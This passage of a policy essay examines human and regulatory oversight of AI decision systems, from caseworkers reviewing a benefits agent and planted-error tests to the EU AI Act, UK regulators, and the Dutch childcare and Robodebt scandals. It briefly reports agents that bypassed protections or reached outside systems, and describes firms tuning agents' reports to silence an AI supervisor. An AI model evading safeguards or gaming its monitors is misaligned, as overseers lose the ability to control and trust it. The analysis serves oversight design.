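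Several conditions probably helped. The algorithm used only past records, while the social workers also knew what the caller had just reported. About five people discussed each family, and they were free to ignore the score. They also had minutes for each case, and a quarter of the discussions lasted at least 15.

The trial compared social workers who had the algorithm with those who didn't. Legal and practical constraints ruled out letting the algorithm decide alone, so the finding that people improved on the algorithm rests on statistical estimates. The trial is better evidence that professionals can use advice well than that they can catch the mistakes of a system that would otherwise act alone.

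Reviewers also do better when they can check the machine's work quickly. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that helps people review court files in debt cases and cites the passages it relies on. With it, reviewers made 62% fewer errors on one legal requirement and about half as many on two others, and took 24% to 34% less time. This fits research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone, but can otherwise make it worse.

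Green seems right that adding a reviewer doesn't make a bad system acceptable, but too pessimistic about what reviewers can do in good conditions. Green accepts that better design might improve review. He proposes that before agencies use an algorithm, they publish evidence that their form of review works and win public approval. The child protection trial is a good example of how to get such evidence.

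### Testing whether the review is real

The simplest test is the override rate, or how often the reviewer rejects the system's recommendation. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. But a plausible override rate is weak evidence that the review works. The caseworker who catches three errors and reverses six correct recommendations overrides 1.5% of the agent's recommendations. That is close to the agent's 2% error rate, even though the review has made the office's decisions less accurate.

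The time reviewers spend on each case is also useful mainly for detecting inadequate review. A caseworker who spends ten seconds on a 30-page file cannot have read it, but one who spends ten minutes may still defer to the agent.

Planting errors is more direct. The office slips files with known mistakes into the queue, counts how many the caseworker catches, and corrects the rest before they affect anyone. The office needs to plant many errors, because with only four, a caseworker who catches just a quarter of errors would still catch at least two about 26% of the time. The planted errors should also resemble the agent's real ones, since a file that belongs to someone else with the same name is much harder to spot than a claimant's birth date in 1870.

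The office can also ask caseworkers to record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation. This reduces over-reliance and shows how often they and the agent disagree. It takes about as long as doing the job without the agent, so it probably makes sense only for a sample of files.

Human review keeps a person in charge only if the caseworker can refuse the system's recommendation. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025) warn in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* that reviewers without training, competence or authority could be worse than none, because they make decisions look legitimate. An inspector could check how often managers reverse the caseworker's refusals and whether refusing hurts the caseworker's performance figures. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. The results of Beck and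 colleagues suggest that caseworkers will let more errors through if approving takes one click and refusing takes a page of writing.

### When the system takes thousands of steps

These tests suit systems that give a person one recommendation at a time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the standard models of oversight were designed for such systems. If the benefits agent takes 50 steps on each of its 600 files, it takes 30,000 steps a day, and a caseworker who approved every step would have less than a second for each.

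The office could require approval only for the final step, stopping the payment. But the caseworker would be judging evidence that the agent had gathered. If the agent opened the wrong person's file, its summary may still fully support the decision, and the caseworker will find the mistake only by checking the original records.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends letting the system act within limits set in advance when there is too little time for a competent review. The office might let its agent read any file but stop at most 20 payments a day, and only after giving each claimant two weeks' notice. People would then limit the harm the agent could do, but they would not control each decision. A stop button is less useful if the agent works faster than anyone can follow. Halting the agent midway could also leave a payment stopped without the claimant being sent the letter that explains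 why.

Little is known about how well people oversee agents in practice. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) examines how software developers supervise their agents, and notes that most earlier work is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks.

### When another AI checks first

Another AI system could check all 600 files and pass only the doubtful ones to the caseworker. A trial with doctors suggests this kind of help can work. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors consulted ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, half of which contained planted errors. Some doctors were also told how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test and shown a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest.

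Finding the doubtful cases does not ensure that people will get them right, however. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. The AI was wrong on 76 of them, so its low confidence was a useful warning. But showing people the AI's two most likely answers significantly improved their accuracy only on the questions the AI had got right.

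If the checking system flags 60 of the 600 files, the caseworker has eight minutes for each. Suppose the 60 include eight of the 12 errors, and the caseworker now catches three-quarters of those, or six. Six errors remain instead of nine. But no person has looked at the other 540 files, so the office has fully automated those decisions, including four wrong ones.

Four is a realistic number only if the two systems make different mistakes. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) notes of its own experiment that agreement between versions of models from the same family is not independent evidence that they are right. If the checker and the agent share a model, both may confuse the same two claimants. The office can find out only by having people review a random sample of the files that the checker cleared. With four errors in 540 files, reviewers would have to read an average of 135 files to find one error,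 which would take 18 hours at eight minutes per file.

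## Why do regulators struggle to supervise autonomous AI?

Unlike a benefits office, which can watch its own agent, a regulator supervises many organisations from outside, mostly by reading what they submit. Reed and colleagues examined supervision in online platforms, data protection, UK financial services and the EU AI Act. They found that regulators in all four areas assume that firms know and control the risks of what they do, that people make the decisions, and that firms can give reasons for them. Autonomous AI makes each assumption less reliable, but to different degrees.

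### What regulators take for granted

Regulators usually hold the firm that uses a technology responsible for it, on the assumption that the firm understands its own business. But a bank that buys an AI agent may not understand it. The developer may keep the agent's weaknesses confidential, or may not know about them either. Reed and colleagues add that an agent may take more risk than the bank would accept, and that the bank would have trouble noticing or correcting this. The AI Act requires developers to document known biases in their training data, but a developer probably can't predict how the risks will differ between a bank in Frankfurt and one in London.

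Firms have lost more knowledge of their AI agents than control over them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published a report on agents in January 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications*, the ICO holds that organisations remain responsible for their agents and can still control what an agent may do and which data it can reach. Reed and colleagues take a similar view, arguing that a firm should limit an agent's scope by technical means instead of relying on a policy of reviewing its decisions.

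The assumption that people make the decisions has held up well in data protection law. The law holds the "controller" responsible, meaning whoever decides why and how to use personal data. Regulators have treated the choice to use an autonomous system as the controller's own decision, even though an agent that chooses its own methods seems to be deciding the "how". The Dutch tax authority's scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. According to Reed and colleagues, the authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate, and the Dutch data protection regulator rejected the argument.

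Laws on online platforms are harder to extend to autonomous AI. The EU's Digital Services Act covers information that one user provides and another requests. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply when a user prompts the platform's own AI to write a post, because the user and the platform have produced it together. The UK's Online Safety Act is broader but still has gaps. When the regulator Ofcom investigated X, it could examine whether the platform had reduced the risk of users encountering illegal AI-generated images, but not how the standalone Grok service created such images. Regulators can't close these gaps by interpreting their powers broadly, because legislatures wrote the laws for a different kind of service.

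Regulators also rely on human decision-making when they judge quality. They seldom have to define a competent decision precisely, because other professionals can recognise one. Reed and colleagues propose that an AI system should do at least as well as a person would in the same situation. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 already applies a similar test by requiring approved vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is workable, but an average error rate can hide how errors are distributed. If caseworkers wrongly stop 2% of payments, the errors probably affect many different kinds of people. An agent with the same error rate would pass the test even if nearly all its mistakes affected claimants who share a name with someone else.

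Regulators want reasons for a failure partly to tell whether it will happen again. Reed and colleagues argue that one breach by an agent is weak evidence of whether that agent, or a similar one, will repeat it. This seems too pessimistic, since an expert can rerun the agent on similar files and count the failures. But a regulator often gets only a written report, so for many supervisory purposes, better access to the agent would be more useful than a fuller explanation.

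Firms also fail to account for themselves when no autonomous AI is involved. Reed and colleagues cite Ofcom's December 2025 review of online platforms' first risk assessments, which found that many left out important information about governance and did not clearly identify who was responsible for the assessment.

### Outcomes, processes and named managers

How well a rule copes with autonomy depends partly on whether it fixes an outcome, a process or a person.

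The GDPR mostly prescribes outcomes. A firm must handle personal data fairly and be able to show that it does. In theory, it shouldn't matter whether an employee or an AI agent caused a failure. Reed and colleagues explain that, in practice, regulators publish guidance and tend to be more lenient with firms that followed it. Regulators also find it hard to justify a severe penalty for an isolated failure, since no system of controls prevents every error. The firm's duty is then closer to due diligence, and the question is again which risks it should have anticipated.

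Process rules avoid some of that argument. A regulator can check whether a firm tested its system, wrote the documents and reported incidents without deciding whether the system is good. These steps make people safer only if legislators chose the right ones. Reed and colleagues argue that the AI Act, which relies heavily on process rules, applies rigid requirements to very different uses and misses risks that nobody anticipated in 2024.

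The UK's Senior Managers Regime for financial firms assigns responsibility to named people. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of these firms, approves each senior manager. A written statement sets out what the manager is responsible for, and the manager must take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in that area. The FCA can penalise a manager who doesn't.

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to examine how AI could change personal finance by 2030. Sheldon Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, drew on 140 written submissions and described five roles that people can have as AI becomes more autonomous:

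- An operator uses AI as a tool.
- A collaborator plans and acts together with it.
- Someone who uses AI as a consultant takes its recommendations and then decides.
- An approver authorises actions that the AI has prepared.
- An observer lets the AI act within set limits and monitors the results.

The Mills Review concludes that the Senior Managers Regime works well for the first three roles. The regime becomes harder to apply when people only approve the AI's actions, and harder still when they only observe them, because a manager may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control.

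This is still a better arrangement than blaming the nearest employee. Unlike a caseworker who approves 600 stops a day, a senior manager can decide whether to use the agent at all and how much power to give it. But it is not yet settled which steps are reasonable for a manager to take. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) notes that in January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance on this by the end of the year. Without guidance, managers can't know when they have done enough, and the FCA will find it hard to prove that a manager did too little. Although the regime can ensure that somebody has to answer the regulator's questions, that person may not know the answers.

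### The EU AI Act after its 2026 amendments

The AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for, with separate rules for the underlying models. It has several layers:

- It bans some uses outright.
- It allows high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit assessment, on certain conditions. The firm that supplies a high-risk system must show that the system meets safety requirements before anyone uses it. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, check the input data, monitor the system, keep logs, and suspend the system if there is reason to think it presents a risk.
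- Developers of general-purpose models, including the language models behind agents, must document how they trained and tested them and pass information to the suppliers who adapt them.
- Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and notify the European Commission when they know they are developing such a model.
- Some systems outside the high-risk category must disclose that they are AI or mark the content they generate. Most others have few obligations.

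White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the AI Omnibus, the amending regulation that postponed the high-risk duties, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Most of those duties were due to begin six days later. The National Law Review reports that the delay covers systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The schedule below also includes the other dates from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

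| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans, and a duty to promote AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, and disclosure rules for some AI systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Two further bans, and a marking deadline for systems already on the market |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
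| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products that EU safety law already covers |

The rules for models therefore apply well before the rules for their riskiest uses. For a year, the Commission's AI Office could discuss compliance with developers but had no power to enforce it. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus did not change the August 2026 enforcement date. If an agent stops benefit payments in an EU country, the AI Office can now act against the developer of its model. The agent would count as high-risk, but the high-risk duties will not apply to the benefits office until December 2027.

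The Omnibus also changed who supervises what. National authorities oversee most high-risk systems, and financial regulators do so for financial firms. The AI Office already had sole charge of a system if one company made both it and its general-purpose model. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that this now extends to cases where two companies in the same group made them. This change is sensible because it lets one regulator see both the model and the product. But supervision remains divided when an independent supplier adapts another firm's model, and important knowledge is most likely to get lost in those cases.

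### What the American state laws cover

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at the developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks. SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties on developers above the same revenue threshold. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds independent audits.

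These laws are narrow by design. SB 53 roughly defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An agent that wrongly stopped a thousand benefit payments would do far less harm than that. The laws also do not provide for supervision of the office or bank that uses an agent. A threshold based on computing operations can also miss a capable model that a developer trained efficiently.

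### Getting information from suppliers

If suppliers and developers hold the important knowledge, a regulator needs a way to get it. The FCA does this indirectly for outsourced services. Regulated firms must get the companies they hire to promise to disclose developments that could seriously affect their work, cooperate with the FCA, and give it access to relevant data and premises. Reed and colleagues say that this led outsourcing companies to offer special contract terms for financial firms. A similar rule would help with the benefits agent, whose records are on the supplier's computers. AI suppliers are likely to resist promises about how an agent will behave, but they have a weaker excuse for refusing access to records.

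The UK can also supervise some suppliers directly. If a supplier's failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it, the Treasury can designate it a "critical third party". The supplier must then submit annual self-assessments and take part in tests of how it would cope with disruption. Freshfields reports that the Treasury Committee has recommended designating major AI providers. Many of these are American, however, and Reed and colleagues warn that the providers' home governments may object. The regime also focuses on keeping services running, and a model that treats customers unfairly may not interrupt services or threaten the system's stability.

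Access is of limited use to regulators who can't understand what they are looking at. Reed and colleagues doubt that regulators have enough expertise, and say that perhaps only the major AI providers do. They give no figures for regulators' staff or pay, so it is hard to tell how large the shortage is or what it would cost to fix. They suggest making providers analyse the systemic risks themselves instead. Providers would have an obvious conflict of interest in doing this, and Microsoft, itself a major provider, funded the research.

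Sharing specialists between regulators would avoid the conflict. Ireland set up a national AI office in July 2026, and one of its tasks, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*, is to give other authorities central access to technical expertise. The Mills Review also urges the FCA to build a relationship with the UK AI Security Institute.

Regulators also have to keep up with new models. The Mills Review counts more than 20 advanced models released between late 2025, when its work began, and July 2026. According to Reed and colleagues, the ICO's main AI guidance over a similar period still dealt only with systems that predate generative AI.

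### Does close monitoring reward ignorance?

Reed and colleagues also argue that regulation can discourage firms from monitoring their own systems closely. A firm that barely monitors its agent can plausibly say that it didn't know about a problem, whereas close monitoring removes that excuse and may oblige the firm to intervene. If the firm learns of a harm too late to prevent it, knowing about it mainly establishes that the firm was responsible. They conclude that firms "will naturally prefer ignorance".

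Liability in court can discourage research in a similar way, but a regulated firm may have to deal with several authorities at once. Reed and colleagues imagine a bank that discovers bias through monitoring required by the FCA. That one finding might be evidence of breaches of FCA rules, the GDPR and the AI Act, and the bank's exposure grows with each regulator involved.

This problem is especially acute when offices have a duty to suspend risky systems. Two offices might run the same faulty agent. One checks 500 files a month, finds a pattern of wrongful stops and has to switch the agent off and bring back its caseworkers at short notice. The other checks five, finds nothing and keeps saving money.

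Reed and colleagues base this argument on incentives and don't measure how often firms respond this way. The law also gives firms reasons to look for problems. A firm that has to demonstrate its compliance can't do so without records, and the ICO promises in its enforcement policy to take self-reporting into account. The incentive to stay ignorant is therefore probably strongest where the law requires "monitoring" without specifying how much. A regulator could reduce that incentive by setting a minimum number of cases to check and by penalising a problem less if the firm found, reported and fixed it. It would have to limit that leniency, though, or firms could treat reporting a problem as permission to continue.

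### When many firms use the same model

A regulator can also supervise every firm properly and still miss a problem. Five lenders might each wrongly reject 10% of creditworthy applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject the same good applicant is one in 100,000. If all five use the same model and it makes the same mistakes everywhere, the chance is one in ten. Applicants who are wrongly rejected can then no longer get a loan by going to another lender, which used to correct most errors. Yet a regulator that inspects the lenders one at a time will find the same 10% error rate in both cases.

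Real lenders would fall between these extremes, since they have different data and policies. But the Mills Review warns that lenders using similar models could withdraw from the same group of customers together. Similar models used for pricing or investment could also amplify market movements. Reed and colleagues point out that agents trained on similar data may settle on the same strategy without their owners communicating. Competition law, which deters firms from coordinating on purpose, may do little to prevent this.

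Sharing models also means that an outage or security breach at one provider could affect many firms on the same day. An update that makes a widely used model slightly worse may be harder to notice. Each firm may receive only a few more complaints, too few to investigate, and the harm may be widespread before anyone connects the complaints. Mills adds that regulators may know little about how many firms depend on the same provider. The Treasury Committee has recommended stress tests designed for AI, which could reveal some of these dependencies before an outage occurs.

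### Would enforcing existing law be enough?

Some regulators and firms think the present rules are adequate and the task is to apply them. The Mills Review mostly supports this view. It found that the UK's framework for financial services is sound, and none of the firms that responded argued for changing the Senior Managers Regime's model of accountability. Firms have an interest in saying so, but the Dutch tax case also shows that a regulator doesn't always need a new law to reject autonomy as an excuse.

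In *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, Stan (2026) reports that in October the ICO named ten developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that had changed how they handle personal data or promised to. The changes include clearer information for the public and stronger checks on safeguards. An eleventh company, xAI, is under formal investigation.

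The ICO has since asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of AI agents, after reports that some agents had bypassed protections or reached outside systems such as Hugging Face. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said that autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO also asked organisations for evidence on six themes, including security, logging and who counts as the controller of an agent. Rijo (2026) says in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the answers will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

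Existing law therefore gave the ICO some leverage, but securing these changes took two years of scrutiny, and some are still only promises. The ICO also says that the way developers train models makes it hard for them to comply with data protection law, and it has raised this with the government. Arguably, a regulator in this position should enforce the law instead of asking ministers for help. Enforcement would test the law properly, but it could also mean ordering companies to stop training or offering models that many other firms now depend on.

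Regulators can't enforce rules where the law doesn't apply. The FCA regulates particular activities, such as giving personal financial advice, and a general-purpose chatbot may influence people's decisions without clearly carrying out any of them. The Mills Review found that around 26% of consumers trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice, while few realise that the usual routes to redress won't apply. It recommended that the FCA examine this regulatory boundary within three to six months and consider asking the government for more powers. Existing law seems largely adequate for establishing that a regulated firm is responsible for its agent, but less so for reaching the companies behind the agent or services that fall outside the rules.

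### Using AI to supervise AI

Regulators mostly review what has already happened, using information that firms choose and analyse. Reed and colleagues want them to have live access to logs, test results and system documentation, and possibly the power to suspend a system. They think regulators will have to automate much of the work because no human team could read all that material.

The Mills Review recommends that the FCA build such a system in stages. AI tools would first help staff search, summarise and check what firms submit. Later, supervisory agents could compare a firm's evidence with the rules, draft requests for more information and exchange data directly with firms' own agents. Other tools would look for patterns in complaints, prices and transactions across firms. This is the most promising part of the plan because no single firm can see those patterns. The tools could recommend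 or prepare an action but not take it, so human supervisors would still make the important decisions. The FCA's board and executives will decide what to do with these recommendations.

Human supervisors could face the same difficulty as the caseworker with 48 seconds per file. Suppose the FCA monitors 1,000 firms, of which ten have a serious problem. A tool that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will produce about 59 alerts, only nine of them genuine. Supervisors who find that most alerts are false may start dismissing them too quickly. The tenth problem firm is among the 941 the tool cleared, and inspecting 50 of those at random would give the FCA only about a 5% chance of finding it.

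The tool may also share the weaknesses of the systems it supervises if both use the same model, as an AI checker at the benefits office might. If a supervisory agent communicates directly with a firm's agent, the firm could adjust its agent's reports until the supervisory agent stopped sending queries, without improving what happens to customers. The FCA could limit these risks by using models from different developers, planting known problems in the data to test whether the tool finds them, and continuing to interview staff and customers at some firms that the tool has cleared.

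It would also be better for an outside body to check the results. The Mills Review says the FCA's own AI should meet the standards the FCA sets for firms, but its plan for AI-enabled supervision names no outside body to check this. The UK AI Security Institute could do the technical testing. Parliament would still need to know how often the tools miss a failing firm and how often staff overrule them, which is a good reason to create the kind of office the House of Lords committee proposed for scrutinising regulators.

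## Can legislatures, courts and voters control how the state uses and approves AI?

A regulator can investigate a bank that misuses an AI agent on the public's behalf, but when a government department misuses one, the ministers who should put things right may have the most to lose from an investigation. Two welfare scandals, in the Netherlands and Australia, show how legislatures, courts and voters have dealt with this problem. In both, the government pursued thousands of innocent people for years before anyone made it stop. Neither scandal involved an AI agent, and the Australian one involved no machine learning.

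### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of fraudulently claiming childcare benefits and told them to repay the benefits in full. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

Harsh rules caused much of the harm. The law had no hardship clause, so a missing signature or an undeclared change in income could mean repaying everything. In 2013 the tax authority also set up a team to look for childcare agencies that helped their clients commit fraud. The team often treated all of an agency's clients as suspects, assuming that 80% of them were guilty, although the tax authority had no figures to support this. In Eindhoven, officials visited 16 childminders from one agency and found no evidence of fraud, but still classified 317 of the agency's clients, almost all of them dual citizens, as fraudsters.

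An algorithm made matters worse. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a self-learning model that scored applications for risk and raised the scores of applicants who did not have Dutch nationality. An official then reviewed the highest-scoring applications, knowing only that the system had rated them high-risk, because it gave no reason for the score.

Parents who appealed got little help from the courts. Until October 2019, the Council of State, the highest administrative court, agreed that the law required full repayment. The National Ombudsman had strongly criticised the Eindhoven case in 2017 and recommended compensation. That year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, also warned colleagues that it was acting wrongly. Neither intervention changed the policy, and the public did not learn of Palmen's warning until 2020.

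The newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws brought the affair to wide attention in September 2018, and a few determined MPs kept demanding documents. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that the government had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and the cabinet resigned the next month. Two months later, voters made Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party the largest again, and he led the next government. The election took place during the pandemic and was about much besides childcare benefits, so the result is hard to read as forgiveness, but it does suggest that voting is a poor way to hold a government to account for a particular system. Palmen later became the state secretary responsible for redress.

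### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services ran the scheme known as Robodebt from July 2015 to November 2019, to recover welfare payments that it believed people had received by under-reporting their earnings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. The department took a person's earnings for the whole year from tax records and divided them by 26 to get an average for each fortnight.
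2. It compared this average with the earnings that the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
3. If the average was higher, it invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported.
4. If they failed to prove it, the department demanded repayment.

Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly reported no earnings for the other 13 fortnights. Their annual earnings of A$26,000 average A$1,000 a fortnight, so they appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned, the department will demand A$6,500 from someone who owes nothing. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so a person might need payslips more than five years old to disprove the debt.

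The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court ruling *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, sometimes by taking money from their tax refunds or bank accounts.

Several institutions had a chance to stop the scheme. In 2014 a legal adviser in another department, Social Services, warned that averaging might be unlawful. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal later rejected averaging in many cases, but each decision settled only one person's debt, and the scheme continued.

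By the end of 2016 the press was reporting many complaints, and in January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that a senior official at Social Services intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigators. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating within the law, and the department restarted it. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor outside the government, warned about the mistake that year, and recalls in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* thinking "they can't possibly have done that".

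In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, advised that parts of the averaging process broke the law. In November claimants brought a class action, and the government said it would no longer raise debts from averages alone.

### What it took to get answers

The first court settlement over Robodebt, in 2021, gave claimants about A$112 million on top of refunds. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration" but found little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew it was unlawful. The judge thought one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation.

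That judgement rested on incomplete evidence. A new government, elected in 2022, set up a royal commission, an inquiry that can compel people to testify and hand over documents. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes its commissioner, Catherine Holmes, on the "dishonesty and collusion" that had hidden the scheme's lack of a legal basis. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), the commission obtained important evidence that claimants and their lawyers had not had access to. The claimants went back to court and added a claim for misfeasance in public office, which means a deliberate or reckless abuse of official power.

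In June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement, under which the government will pay a further A$475 million in compensation. SBS reports about 125,000 registered claimants, which means roughly A$3,500 each after deductions. The government did not admit liability, and no trial will test the misfeasance claim. Some people who asked for an individual assessment will have waited more than a decade for money, since Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says their payments should start in mid-2028.

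Hardly anyone has faced personal consequences. The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026 that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading the Ombudsman and the other by misleading colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet submission. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, who as minister authorised work on the proposal and later became prime minister. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution, because their admissions to its investigators were inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak. Powers to compel answers can therefore help a public body establish the truth but prevent anyone from being punished. In terms of Bovens's account of accountability, Australia improved much more at questioning officials than at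 imposing consequences on them.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, a body to monitor and audit them, and a duty on officials to help the Ombudsman. It also recommended that departments make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. In its *Government Response* (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, 2023), the government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle. But it rejected the commission's further suggestion to repeal the exemption that keeps Cabinet documents out of freedom of information requests, arguing that Cabinet needs frank advice. That argument is reasonable in general, but the Cabinet committee that approved Robodebt did not get frank advice, and secrecy made this harder for others to notice.

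### How much of the harm came from the technology?

Robodebt's central calculation was simple enough to do on a pocket calculator. The tribunal members who rejected it understood it, and no expert had to interpret a neural network to find the error. It was harder to find out what lawyers had advised and who had read the advice.

LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* explains that the department had used averaging before, and that the main legal objection was to using an annual average as the only basis for a debt. Officials working by hand could have made the same legal mistake, but automation made it possible to do so 433,000 times, partly because the department moved the work of checking onto the people it was accusing.

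If officials had answered the Ombudsman honestly and ministers had acted on the result, about four-fifths of the scheme's reviews might never have happened. The royal commission considered that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality became apparent at the beginning of 2017. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's response lists 220,439 reviews before then and 928,751 under later versions. These figures give only a rough indication of how much the officials' silence added, because the response is a political document that blames a previous government, and a review did not always lead to an unlawful debt. If the 2014 legal advice had reached Cabinet, there might have been no scheme at all.

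In the Dutch case, it is harder to separate the harm done by the risk model from the harm done by the rules and assumptions around it. The model probably directed suspicion at particular families, and its unexplained scores were harder for officials to disagree with. But even without the model, many parents would have been hurt by the full-repayment rule, which the courts long accepted, and by the tax authority's own 80% assumption.

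Both cases show that a government can avoid answering for a system that is easy to explain, which suggests that automation weakens accountability less directly than critics of AI sometimes claim. An opaque AI agent could make this worse. Australian officials had to conceal something they knew, but an official whose agent has wrongly stopped thousands of payments might truthfully tell the Ombudsman that nobody knows why. An anti-corruption body would then have no misleading statement to find.

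### Algocracy and the duty to explain

The philosopher John Danaher, who argues that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome, is more worried about algorithms in government. His *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) concerns public decision-making that algorithms increasingly organise and constrain. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Good results don't make a public decision legitimate by themselves. People must also be able to take part in the process and understand it.
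2. Governments will rely more and more on algorithms, because algorithms often get better results.
3. The algorithms that get the best results may be ones that people cannot follow or usefully take part in.
4. Better decisions may therefore come at the expense of legitimacy.

Danaher adapts this from an objection to rule by experts, which says that people can reasonably reject the idea that they must obey someone just because that person knows best. He considers resisting such systems, or accommodating them by, for instance, having people review their decisions or improving people's own abilities. He doubts that either approach will be enough.

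The first step in Danaher's argument is the most doubtful. Few citizens understand how a central bank sets interest rates, and most do not think this makes the rates illegitimate. They rely on other people to understand the decision and on a parliament that can change the bank's instructions. If that is enough, then legitimacy requires somebody in the chain of oversight to understand what the algorithm does, and Danaher's worry applies mainly to systems that nobody understands, a smaller class that arguably includes large language models.

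Seth Lazar, another philosopher, is more specific about what governments owe people. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar argues that the right people must exercise power, through proper procedures as well as for good ends. Citizens can check this only if those in power explain themselves, so those in power owe explanations to the community as a whole as well as to the individuals subject to their decisions.

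An adequate explanation therefore has to cover how a system was authorised as well as how it reached its result. Robodebt letters could have explained income averaging to every recipient, and a determined recipient could have worked out that the result was wrong. But the letters would not have revealed that lawyers had doubted the scheme's legality, or that ministers had approved a proposal that left out averaging. The public needed to know this to judge whether the government had any right to demand the money. Most of this information has nothing to do with how software works, so a government can be obliged to provide it, and able to, even for an AI agent whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct. It can say who authorised the agent, under what law, with what evidence that it worked, and who can switch it off.

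### Could AI make government easier to scrutinise?

Danaher assumes that more capable government will be harder to understand. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, agrees that this has been true in the United States since Congress created the first modern federal regulator, for the railways, in 1887. Caputo calls the problem the "capability-accountability trap". Agencies need expertise to govern complicated technology, but that expertise makes their decisions hard for courts, Congress and the public to follow. American law responded by requiring agencies to keep records and give reasons, but these requirements eventually slowed agencies down. The Environmental Protection Agency took three years to revise one limit on air pollution, and had to deal with 700,000 public comments and write a 200-page introduction to the rule.

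Caputo thinks the Supreme Court has tried to escape the trap by making government simpler. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, in June 2026, it ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. Voters now have a clearer idea of whom to blame, but Caputo thinks the Court is sacrificing expertise that the country needs. Another drawback is that the president can fire an agency head for investigating the state's own use of AI.

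Caputo's alternative is to use AI to make complicated decisions cheaper to understand. Overseers could use it to search enormous records, translate technical language and pick out the assumptions on which a decision depends. Agencies are already adopting the technology, having reported 3,611 uses of AI, of which they classed 445 as high-impact. Caputo proposes three legal changes to go with it:

- Each agency would keep a file on every AI system it uses in its decisions, covering the system's purpose, testing, monitoring and versions.
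- If an update to the system in effect changed the rule that the agency applies, the agency would have to go through the legal process for changing a rule.
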